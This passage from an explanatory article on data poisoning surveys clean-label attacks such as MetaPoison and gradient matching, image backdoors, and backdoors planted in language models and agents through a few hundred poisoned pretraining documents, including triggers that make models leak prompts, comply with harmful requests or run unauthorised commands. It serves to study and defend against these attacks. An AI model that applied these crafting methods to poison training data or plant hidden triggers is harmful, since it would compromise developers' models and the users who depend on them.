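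Centring the target input among the poisons in feature space gives the attacker a margin for error when the victim's feature extractor differs from the one used to craft them. It doesn't solve the problem of a victim who trains from scratch, because the attacker still has to position the poisons using an existing network's feature space.

### Looking two training steps ahead

MetaPoison dealt with training from scratch by going back to the bilevel problem and the attacker's loss A. Muñoz-González and colleagues' failed attempt on deep networks had traced the poison's effect through 60 to 200 training steps. Huang and colleagues traced it through two:

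w₁ = w₀ − η∇L(D ∪ P, w₀)

w₂ = w₁ − η∇L(D ∪ P, w₁)

change the pixels of P in the direction that lowers A(w₂)

The weights w₂ depend on the poison through both steps, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects A(w₂). After each change to the poison, the attacker limits how far it differs from the original pictures. Huang and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 out of 255, plus a slight shift in colour.

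Two steps are a tiny part of a training run, but the poison's effect accumulates because the victim trains on each poison once per epoch (one pass through the training data). In one test, the researchers used a version of A that falls below zero only when the attack succeeds. Crafting lowered the average of A after two steps from about 9 to about 4, so the target input was still classified correctly at that point. But victims that trained on the poison for 200 epochs often misclassified the target. Looking one step ahead was not enough, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve worked only slightly better.

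Poison crafted this way against a single surrogate was useless against new victims. The direction in which an image pushes the weights depends on their current values. A network that has just started training has crude features, while one near the end fits most of its training images and gets only small gradients from them. Two networks with different random starting weights can also reach the same accuracy with different features. If the attacker fits the poison to one network at one epoch, the poison exploits peculiarities of weights that the victim's training will almost certainly never pass through.

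Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates at once, each at a different epoch of training. In each round, they ran the two look-ahead steps on a copy of every surrogate, averaged the attacker's loss over all 24, and changed the poison to lower that average. Then they trained each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. When a surrogate reached the last scheduled epoch, they restarted it with new random weights. Over 60 rounds, this tuned the poison to many stages of training and many random starts. The success rate rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at about 24. Varying the starting weights mattered less, raising the success rate from 51% to 60%.

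When the victim fine-tuned an existing network, the attack reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images, and it did not need an overlay. For victims trained from scratch, the researchers chose ten target birds and trained six networks on each bird's poison. With 500 poisoned dog images, a poison rate of 1%, ResNet20, a common image network, classified the birds as dogs 72% of the time. Success rates for other networks and pairs of classes ranged from 40% to 90%. Success rates fell sharply when the poison rate was cut from 1% to 0.1%, and varied a lot between target inputs of the same class. Accuracy on other images hardly changed.

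MetaPoison's poisons do not share the target input's features. When Huang and colleagues plotted the features during training, the poisons stayed near their own class and the target input gradually moved towards them. The poisons also work when only some of them are used. A random 500 out of 5,000 crafted poisons worked slightly better than 500 crafted as a set, which helps an attacker who can't tell which pictures a developer will collect.

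The researchers ran a black-box test on Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the model's architecture or how it was trained. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with poison crafted on ResNet20. When 0.5% of the images were poisoned, more than 15% of attacks succeeded, which is only a few of the 20 models they trained. The test was black-box only with respect to the algorithm, because the researchers had all the clean training data.

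### Matching the gradient of a mislabelled example

MetaPoison takes a lot of computation because each round involves training steps on clean and poisoned data for all 24 surrogates. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs much less, called gradient matching. If the fish were in the training data with the label "dog", its gradient would push the weights towards the wrong answer. Gradient matching alters correctly labelled dog images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction.

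A short calculation shows why this helps the attacker. Let g be the gradient of the victim's training loss at some step and a the gradient of the attacker's loss A. The victim moves the weights from w to w − ηg. For a small step, the attacker's loss becomes approximately

A(w − ηg) ≈ A(w) − η a·g = A(w) − η‖a‖‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The step size and the lengths of the gradients are positive, so the sign of the change depends only on the angle. If it is less than 90 degrees, the step that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's.

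The approximation ignores curvature, which can make a large step overshoot. Let K be the fastest rate at which the gradient of A can change as the weights move. The error is then at most Kη²‖g‖², so the attacker's loss is certain to fall if

η < ‖a‖ cos θ / (K‖g‖)

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned from some point in training onwards, training approaches weights where the gradient of A is zero. The attack can still fail, because A can level off before the target input is misclassified.

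To craft the poison, the attacker takes one trained surrogate, holds its weights w fixed, and changes the pixels to minimise

1 − cos(∇A(w), Σ_i ∇ℓ(p_i, w))

where ℓ(p_i, w) is the training loss on poison p_i. The formula compares only the directions of the gradients because their lengths change too much over a training run to match throughout.

The theorem assumes that the attacker's gradient aligns with the gradient of all the training data at every step, but the attacker aligns only the poison's share of that gradient, at one set of weights. To test whether this is enough, the researchers measured the alignment while training ResNet-18, another common image network. Early in training, the alignment was positive with or without poison. Later it turned negative on clean data, where ordinary training works against the attacker, but it stayed positive to the end on poisoned data.

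Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. Their own attack, gradient matching, takes roughly one epoch's worth once the attacker has a trained surrogate, because it processes only the poisoned images. For ImageNet, they estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 days on a single graphics processor, while gradient matching took less than four hours. They didn't have to train the surrogate either, because they could download one already trained on ImageNet.

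The researchers also had to allow for data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and mirroring each picture during training. Poison crafted without augmentation succeeded every time against victims that did not use it, but only 32.5% of the time against victims that did. When they randomly cropped and mirrored the pictures while crafting the poison, the success rate against victims that used augmentation rose to 91.25%.

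On CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 1% and pixel changes of up to 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts against ResNet-18, and MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5%. When the researchers put the older objectives into their own crafting program, feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time and the bullseye polytope 3.75%. Both did much better against a six-layer network when pixels could change by up to 32, with feature collision reaching 52.5%, so they can sometimes work against victims trained from scratch.

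On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images with pixel changes of at most 8 achieved an 80% success rate against ResNet-18. The ImageNet tests used about ten target inputs with one victim model for each, so this figure could easily be off by ten points or more. The surrogate had also been trained on a clean copy of the victim's own dataset. Results on Google Cloud AutoML were weaker, even with pixel changes of up to 32. That test used five trained models and one target input, an otter meant to be classified as a Labrador. All five models ranked Labrador among their top five answers, but only one ranked it first.

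### The same attacks under equal conditions

The papers that introduced these methods used different networks, pictures and limits on pixel changes, so the methods' success rates are hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the original set-ups, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials for each.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
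|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| A more common training method, with data augmentation | 51% | 12% |
| Extractor pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Victim with a different architecture from the surrogate | 4% | 16% |
| Mirror image of the target input at test time | 7% | 40% |

Both attacks are fragile, but under different conditions. Feature collision had no fixed limit on pixel changes, and one of its poisons, made from a picture of a cat, was no longer recognisable. With a fixed limit, it nearly stopped working. The convex polytope attack kept most of its success under that limit but lost it under ordinary training. It improved when the extractor had been trained on a different dataset, which is the usual situation in fine-tuning.

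The mirror-image test matters for attacks on physical objects because an attacker who wants a camera to miss a particular car doesn't know exactly which picture the camera will take. A new angle or different light changes a picture much more than flipping it does. Huang and colleagues had some success by crafting MetaPoison against more than ten altered versions of one target input, but the attack succeeded less often than it did with a single fixed picture.

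Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that an attack's success rate can change with the size of the dataset even when the poison rate stays the same. When they increased the dataset from 500 images to 50,000 and kept the poison rate at 1%, the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%. Comparing two attacks at the same poison rate but on datasets of different sizes can therefore rank them wrongly.

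The researchers tested every attack in their benchmark under the same conditions. Pixels could change by at most 8, and all methods used the same randomly drawn target inputs and base images. In the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning test, 25 of 2,500 training images were poison, and only the victim model's final layer was trained. In the test where the victim was trained from scratch, 500 of 50,000 images were poison. The researchers ran similar tests on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The black-box victims had architectures that the attacker had not used to craft the poison.

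| Attack | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, white-box | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 0% |
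| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 0% |

The bullseye polytope attack is a serious threat when the attacker has the victim's feature extractor, such as a publicly downloadable one. With an unfamiliar extractor, it did hardly better than the other attacks. Gradient matching was the only attack with much success against models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The bullseye polytope scored higher on TinyImageNet, but with only 25 trials the difference could be due to chance. The benchmark did not include MetaPoison, so the comparison with it relies on tests by Geiping and colleagues.

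Gradient matching's 26% is an average over three victim architectures. The attack succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18, which was also the surrogate's architecture, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. Geiping and colleagues reported twice the 45% for ResNet-18 in a different test, probably in large part because that test allowed pixel changes of up to 16. On the benchmark, they raised the average to 41% by using six surrogates, two of each architecture. Success against VGG11 rose to 35%, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can partly compensate by using surrogates of the likely ones.

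Extra surrogates also helped the older attacks when the attacker could supply a lot of poison. When Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 250 poisons, a tenth of the training data, in the fine-tuning test, feature collision succeeded against 17% of black-box victims with poisons crafted on one surrogate and 69% with poisons crafted on several. The low black-box figures in the table are for an attacker with one surrogate and little poison, and an attacker with more of both can succeed more often.

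### Results from 2026

Researchers still use these attacks to test defences. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran three of them on CIFAR-10 to evaluate a method for cleaning training data, and reported how often each succeeded without a defence. They followed the benchmark's procedure, with 500 poisons and 20 trials per setting.

| Largest pixel change | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
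|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 100% | 75% |
| 16 | 25% | 100% | 95% |
| 22 | 35% | 95% | 100% |

In the first two attacks, the victim fine-tuned a feature extractor that the attacker knew, while in gradient matching the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and the attacker knew its architecture and training procedure. The attacks rank in the same order as in the earlier benchmark, and feature collision is still weak even with much larger pixel changes than the benchmark allowed.

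At a limit of 8, gradient matching succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 45 of 100 for the same architecture in the benchmark. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, and its cause is unclear because the poison count and most of the training settings were the same. On Tiny ImageNet, where Han and colleagues trained the victim from scratch, the bullseye polytope succeeded in 30% of trials. The benchmark's rate was 44%, but with 20 or 25 trials, the difference could be due to chance.

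The attackers in these newer tests all knew the victim's extractor or architecture, so the figures don't update the benchmark's black-box results. But a separate group got high success rates with gradient matching at the benchmark's own limit on pixel changes, which makes it harder to attribute the method's success to its inventors' choices.

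## How does poison plant a backdoor?

Feature collision and gradient matching make a model misclassify one chosen input. A backdoor lets the attacker do this to almost any input by adding the trigger to it. Suppose the trigger is a sticker, and the poison consists of pictures of stop signs that have the sticker and are labeled "speed limit". The sticker then works as a shortcut, because the model can predict the label on those pictures by detecting the sticker and ignoring the rest of the sign.

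### Why clean data don't resist the trigger

A linear classifier with two kinds of input shows how the shortcut forms. It gives each picture a score

s = w·x + v·m

and answers "speed limit" if s is positive and "stop" if it is negative. Here x is the ordinary features of the sign, and m is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. With the usual logistic loss, each training example pushes the trigger's weight v by an amount proportional to

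m (y − σ(s))

where y is 1 for the label "speed limit" and 0 for "stop", and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability the model gives to "speed limit".

Clean pictures have m = 0, so they don't push v. Suppose the ordinary features of a stop sign contribute −4 to the score. If the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a stop sign and labels it "speed limit", the model at first gives that label a probability of 0.018, and the picture pushes v upwards with a force of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Once v exceeds 4, the model classifies a typical stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit. Only the penalty on extreme weights holds v back, whereas in the earlier example with two class means, the clean points pulled back harder the further the attacker moved the boundary. The poison also pushes w, but the clean pictures outnumber it and push w the other way.

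A deep network has no ready-made m, so it has to learn to detect the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) found signs of this in a network that reads handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in a corner that was dark in all the clean images. After training, some filters in the network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger. A second network, trained on road signs, had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the trigger was present.

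The attack on digits worked for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The networks misread at least 99.9% of images with the single-pixel trigger as the attacker intended, while their error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. For the road signs, the researchers used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a sticky note. Each trigger caused the network to classify more than 90% of stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow sticky note on it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

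Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker was a dishonest company hired to train a customer's model. They planted the backdoors through training examples, but for some of the digit attacks they also had to adjust the training step size or batch size, which someone who only contributes data can't do.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger. For them m is 0, so the test scores don't depend on v, however large it is.

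The road-sign results show that a backdoor can still lower accuracy on clean images. With the bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, which a developer might attribute to chance. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Someone who checked each class separately could have noticed this larger drop, but it would not have revealed the trigger.

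Testing likely triggers doesn't help much either. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, put backdoors in a face-recognition model so that it would identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as a person of the attacker's choice. Other glasses never set off the backdoor. The model's accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained on clean data.

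### How little the attacker needs to know

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the victim model and had none of its training data. To a dataset of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, they added 57 pictures of other faces with purple sunglasses edited onto them, all labelled as one chosen person. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The attacker could make the sunglasses hard to see in the training data by blending them into each face at 20% strength, then use them at full strength against the trained model.

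Those 57 pictures were about 0.01% of the dataset, which makes the attack look more efficient than it was. In every epoch, the training program drew the same number of pictures of each person, 115,470 in total, and 57 is 0.05% of that. The average person had fewer than 500 pictures, so the poison was also more than a tenth of the pictures the model could use to learn about the chosen person.

The choice of trigger mattered a lot. The attacker needed about ten times as much poison with faint black-framed glasses as with the sunglasses, and 57 pictures with the large version of the frames achieved a success rate of only 7%. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face. Real glasses were less reliable than glasses edited into photographs. When five volunteers posed in a real pair of sunglasses, 40 poisoned examples were enough for every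 photograph of two of them to set off the backdoor, but some photographs of the other three still failed after 200.

An attacker who knows the victim's feature extractor could choose a better trigger, because an extractor can make one trigger harder to plant and another easier. In tests by Chen and colleagues on a network trained from scratch, a blended Hello Kitty cartoon reached 96% with 230 poisons and a pattern of random noise reached 97% with 115. When they instead froze a ready-made extractor and trained only the final layer, the cartoon needed 1,154 poisons to reach 93%, but the noise reached 99.9% with 11.

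### Clean-label backdoors

All of these attacks used dirty-label poison, which a human checker can spot. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) that even a crude filter helps the checker. They hid 100 poisons among 50,000 images and trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images. The 300 images whose labels the classifier rated least likely included about 20 of the poisons.

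An attacker can instead keep the labels correct by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues found this ineffective. Even when a quarter of a class's images had the trigger, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class.

In the linear classifier, suppose a speed-limit sign's ordinary features contribute +4 to the score. With the trigger added and v still at 0, the model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.982. The picture's push on v is therefore only 0.018, about one fifty-fifth of the push from the mislabelled stop sign. The model has little left to learn from the picture, so it hardly learns the trigger.

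Turner and colleagues therefore made the pictures hard to classify before adding the trigger. If the attacker alters the speed-limit sign so that its ordinary features contribute 0, the model is undecided and the push rises to 0.5, about 28 times as much. They did this in two ways:

- They used a generative network, which turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. They found the lists that best reproduced a picture of the chosen class and one of another class, mixed them, and generated a picture part of the way between the two.
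- They changed the pixels slightly to raise the loss of a surrogate model, as Fowl and colleagues later did to whole datasets.

Both methods produced working backdoors from pictures that still matched their labels. The researchers also made the trigger fainter, and repeated it in all four corners so that random cropping and mirroring during training would not remove it.

Another approach, the hidden-trigger backdoor, keeps the trigger out of the training data. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the attacker alters correctly labelled pictures so that the network computes nearly the same features for them as for pictures with the trigger. This is feature collision aimed at a pattern instead of a single input, and it depends on the feature extractor in the same way.

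Clean-label attacks are generally harder to carry out. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), they need a higher poison rate than dirty-label backdoors and still succeed less often. Both clean-label backdoors in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark also did poorly. Clean-label attacks tend to require more knowledge as well. Turner and colleagues assumed by default that the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training procedure, although they also tested an attacker who knew less. *Narcissus* (2022) criticises earlier clean-label attacks for relying on knowledge of the entire training set, and describes one that needs only representative examples of the chosen class and a poison rate of 0.05%, or 25 images in a dataset of 50,000. The difficulty of clean-label attacks may therefore be partly due to the design of the earlier ones.

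### Choosing which pictures to poison

A dirty-label attacker who can see the training data can improve the attack by carefully choosing which images to poison. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, studied an attacker who can alter a few images in a dataset but knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training method. Earlier selection methods mostly scored each image separately and took the highest-scoring ones. Those images can be very similar, which wastes some of the few the attacker can alter.

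Yang and colleagues instead choose pictures that together represent the whole dataset. They run every picture outside the chosen class through a public feature extractor and group the results into as many clusters as there are poisons. From each cluster they take the picture nearest the centre, add the trigger and change the label. They compared this method with random choice and five earlier methods, using two triggers, a small patch and a pattern blended over the whole image. Each figure below is the average attack success rate over five runs.

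| Dataset and trigger | Poison count and rate | Random choice | Best earlier method | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 20 (0.04%) | 81.2% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 20 (0.04%) | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, patch | 150 (0.15%) | 83.8% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, blended | 100 (0.10%) | 93.3% | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| Imagenette, patch | 23 (0.25%) | 68.3% | 87.4% | 96.1% |
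| Imagenette, blended | 94 (1%) | 86.3% | 92.6% | 95.0% |

The improvement likely occurs because the model has to learn that the trigger overrides any picture. If most of the poisoned pictures were of red trucks, the model might learn the trigger only in combination with a red truck. Typical pictures also seem to work better than unusual ones. Taking a random picture from each cluster instead of the central one lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 with the patch by 7.4 points. A method that spread the poison out to cover even the most isolated pictures had a success rate of only about 51%.

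Choosing the pictures took 21 seconds for CIFAR-10. The poison also worked on other architectures, though success fell to about 90% on a transformer, a different type of network from the others tested. The study held the amount of poison nearly constant, so it doesn't show how many randomly chosen pictures would match 20 well-chosen ones. Even an attacker who chose pictures at random succeeded 81% of the time by altering 20 images out of 50,000.

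### Fitting the trigger to the data

The attacker can also design the trigger around the clean data. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, start from the best answer that any classifier could give after training on poisoned data. Let ρ be the poison rate, p(x) how common an image like x is among clean images, and q(x) how common it is among images with the trigger. If c(x) is the probability that a clean model would give the attacker's label, an ideal victim model gives it a probability of

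[(1 − ρ) p(x) c(x) + ρ q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ q(x)]

Suppose the poison rate is 1% and a clean model would give the attacker's label a probability, c(x), of 0. If images like x are as common among images with the trigger as among those without it, the poisoned model gives the label a probability of 1%. The probability passes 50% when they are more than 99 times as common with the trigger, and it reaches 91% when they are 1,000 times as common. An attacker with little poison therefore needs a trigger that produces images unlike any in the clean data, such as the bright pixel in the dark corner.

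Wang and colleagues compute the trigger with two networks. One generates a slightly different change for each image, altering each pixel by at most 4 out of 255, and the other estimates how common the resulting images are among clean data. The researchers train the two alternately until the altered images are of a kind rarely found in clean data. The trigger varies from image to image, but the poison is still static because the attacker finishes it before the victim starts training.

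They compared their trigger with six others at three poison rates. These are the attack success rates at the lowest, 0.5%, for five of the six and their own:

| Trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (road signs) | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 96.1% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 92.0% | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| Faint hidden pattern (SSBA) | 100% | 48.3% | 86.2% | 50.2% |
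| Reduced colour detail (BppAttack) | 9.9% | 5.1% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| High-frequency detail (WaveAttack) | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 91.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The new trigger did much better than some other faint triggers, which needed more poison. It had no clear advantage over the visible patch, so the study gives no evidence that a trigger fitted to the data needs less poison than a crude one. Its benefits are that people can't easily see it and that it lasts. After the developer fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model on clean data, the new backdoor still succeeded 60% of the time, while none of the others exceeded about 5%.

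The attacker needs clean data and a clean surrogate model, but no knowledge of the victim. When Wang and colleagues used a much smaller surrogate on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time before any defence. After one fine-tuning defence, its success rate fell to 13%, compared with 79% for the larger surrogate.

### Are 5, 10 and 20 per cent realistic?

Some studies use far more poison than these attacks need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested poison rates of 5%, 10% and 20% on three simple classifiers, using pictures of digits and of clothing. With a white square as the trigger, the attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in all 18 tests. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 points, compared with up to 7.1 points for random label flips at the same rates.

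Raising the poison rate from 5% to 20% gained the attacker almost nothing, because 5% was already more than enough. The study was small, with one random seed, no deep networks and 8,000 training images per dataset, so these rates meant poisoning 400 to 1,600 images. One supplier might plausibly provide 400 images for a small specialist dataset, but poisoning 5% of a million images would take 50,000.

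In 2017, Chen and colleagues called attacks that need around 20% of the training data impractical for deep learning. The amounts of poison in the results above, 20 images in 50,000 and 57 in 600,000, are much closer to what one person could supply. Both results used dirty-label poison, though, so that person would also have to control the labels or get wrong ones past a checker.

### When the model learns the backdoor

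A model often learns the trigger before it has finished learning the main task. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Li and colleagues, who tracked the loss during training and found that models learned backdoor examples faster than clean ones. This fits the linear classifier, in which every poisoned example pushes the same weight in the same direction. To recognise cats, by contrast, a network has to combine many features that vary from picture to picture.

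Liu and colleagues looked at how a network's last hidden layer represented clean and poisoned images at different stages of training, and found that the timing depended on the trigger:

- Images with a visible patch quickly formed a cluster of their own. Later, this divided into smaller clusters that reflected what the pictures originally showed.
- Images with a blended pattern also separated early, into a compact cluster. The network kept very little information about the original pictures.
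- Images with a subtle warp as the trigger stayed mixed in with clean ones at first, and separated only later in training.
- Clean-label poison made by Turner and colleagues' method was scattered among several classes at first, then gradually merged with the class on its labels.

These observations come from two-dimensional plots, which can make clusters look more distinct than they are. The researchers also added random noise inside the networks to measure the information in each layer. The first three attacks poisoned 10% of the images, about 5,000 in CIFAR-10. When Liu and colleagues cut the rate to 1%, the networks learned the blended and warped triggers less consistently. With only 20 poisons, each seen once per epoch, a backdoor may well take longer to form.

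## How much poison does a large language model need?

A large language model learns much as an image classifier does. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and training adjusts its weights to make the token that actually comes next more likely. Nobody labels the data, so someone who gets a document into the training data chooses both the inputs and the answers, and the distinction between clean-label and dirty-label poison largely disappears.

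Developers train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, and continues with preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Developers check post-training data more carefully than web text, so an outsider's best chance to poison the model is in pretraining, but the effect then has to last through post-training.

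### Poison as a share of the data

Researchers at first measured the attacker's resources as a percentage of the pretraining data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. At 0.1%, 100 million of those tokens were poison. The poison was invented conversations between a user and an assistant, scattered at random through the data. The attacker knew nothing about the model's design or the format the developer would later use for conversations. The researchers tried four attacks and tested the models after supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

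| What the poison taught the model | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, which may contain private instructions | Yes | Above 1 billion weights, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
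| Favour one side of a comparison between products or facts | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The trigger for harmful requests still changed the models' answers, but often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on too little data to learn such complex behaviour. Another likely reason is that the post-training data contained safe answers to harmful requests, which directly contradicted the poisoned examples, but nothing that contradicted the examples for the gibberish trigger.

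The researchers then repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. It clearly worked down to 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens. But every model had trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether the attack's success depended on the share of poison or the amount.

A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight, which means 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of the training data, that is 260 million tokens, and larger models are harder to attack because they train on more text. If the attacker needs only a fixed amount of poison, the extra text doesn't make larger models harder to attack.

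### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by varying the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. In each of the eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

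The backdoor was again the gibberish attack. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers tested each model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability of an average token, so ordinary prose scores low and random text scores high. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably worse.

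Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity at the end of training by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack didn't succeed at any size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The largest model therefore learned the backdoor with a poison rate about a twentieth as high. The models also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

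Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They found a clear effect with a million tokens of poison but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with about 420,000 poisoned tokens and failed with about 170,000.

The shortcut mechanism gives one reason to expect that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, since clean text does little to oppose a backdoor. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for any dilution by the extra clean text. However, models of the same size gave similar results when trained on half and twice the usual amount of clean data, which suggests that there is little dilution to make up for.

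However, the researchers tried only three poison counts, so the experiment would have given the same result if the minimum were 110 documents for one model and 240 for another. It does show that the minimum changed by less than a factor of 2.5 while the clean data grew more than twentyfold.

### Density, order and forgetting

Pretraining many large models is expensive, so for further tests Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion weights. Its developers had published copies saved at many points during training. The researchers planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German.

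The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth). In another set of runs, they varied the overall poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Density also mattered somewhat, since the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed into fewer batches. The researchers hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poison, and a batch counts as one step however many poisoned examples it contains. This would rarely matter to an outsider whose few hundred documents are scattered among millions of others.

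To test whether the timing of the poison matters, the researchers took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and just before the end. They trained each copy on batches made up entirely of poison, with the same step size. The backdoor reached a high success rate in all three after four batches, or about 4,100 examples, regardless of how much clean text the copy had already trained on. Packing the poison so densely wastes much of it, but the gap between 4,100 and 250 is still a reason not to assume that 250 examples is the right number for every backdoor.

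The backdoor faded when training continued on clean text alone. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the model with three mixtures until the attack succeeded almost every time, then trained it for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. The success rate fell slowly, and at a different speed for each mixture, but three mixtures are too few to show why the speeds differed. In another run, five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining left a backdoor that still worked some of the time after the remaining clean batches. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off this backdoor too, but the clean training soon stopped that almost entirely.

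Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned two existing assistants, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on data that taught them to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. A hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack on Llama needed. When the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo was a switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Step size had a larger effect than the amount of clean data, with the number of poisoned examples needed rising from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the step size to a sixteenth.

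The order of the poisoned examples mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Spreading them evenly through the data worked best, while placing them at the start was mostly ineffective because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through post-training, so they didn't show that the gibberish backdoor would reach users. They tested the German backdoor in a simplified way, by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the attack success rate to almost zero in Pythia and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the test was severe, because the training directly opposed the behaviour the attacker wanted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't normally train against it.

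### Backdoors in agents

An agent is a model that can act, for example by running commands on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison in the pretraining data could make an agent run an unauthorised command even after clean post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on terminal tasks and general conversations, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

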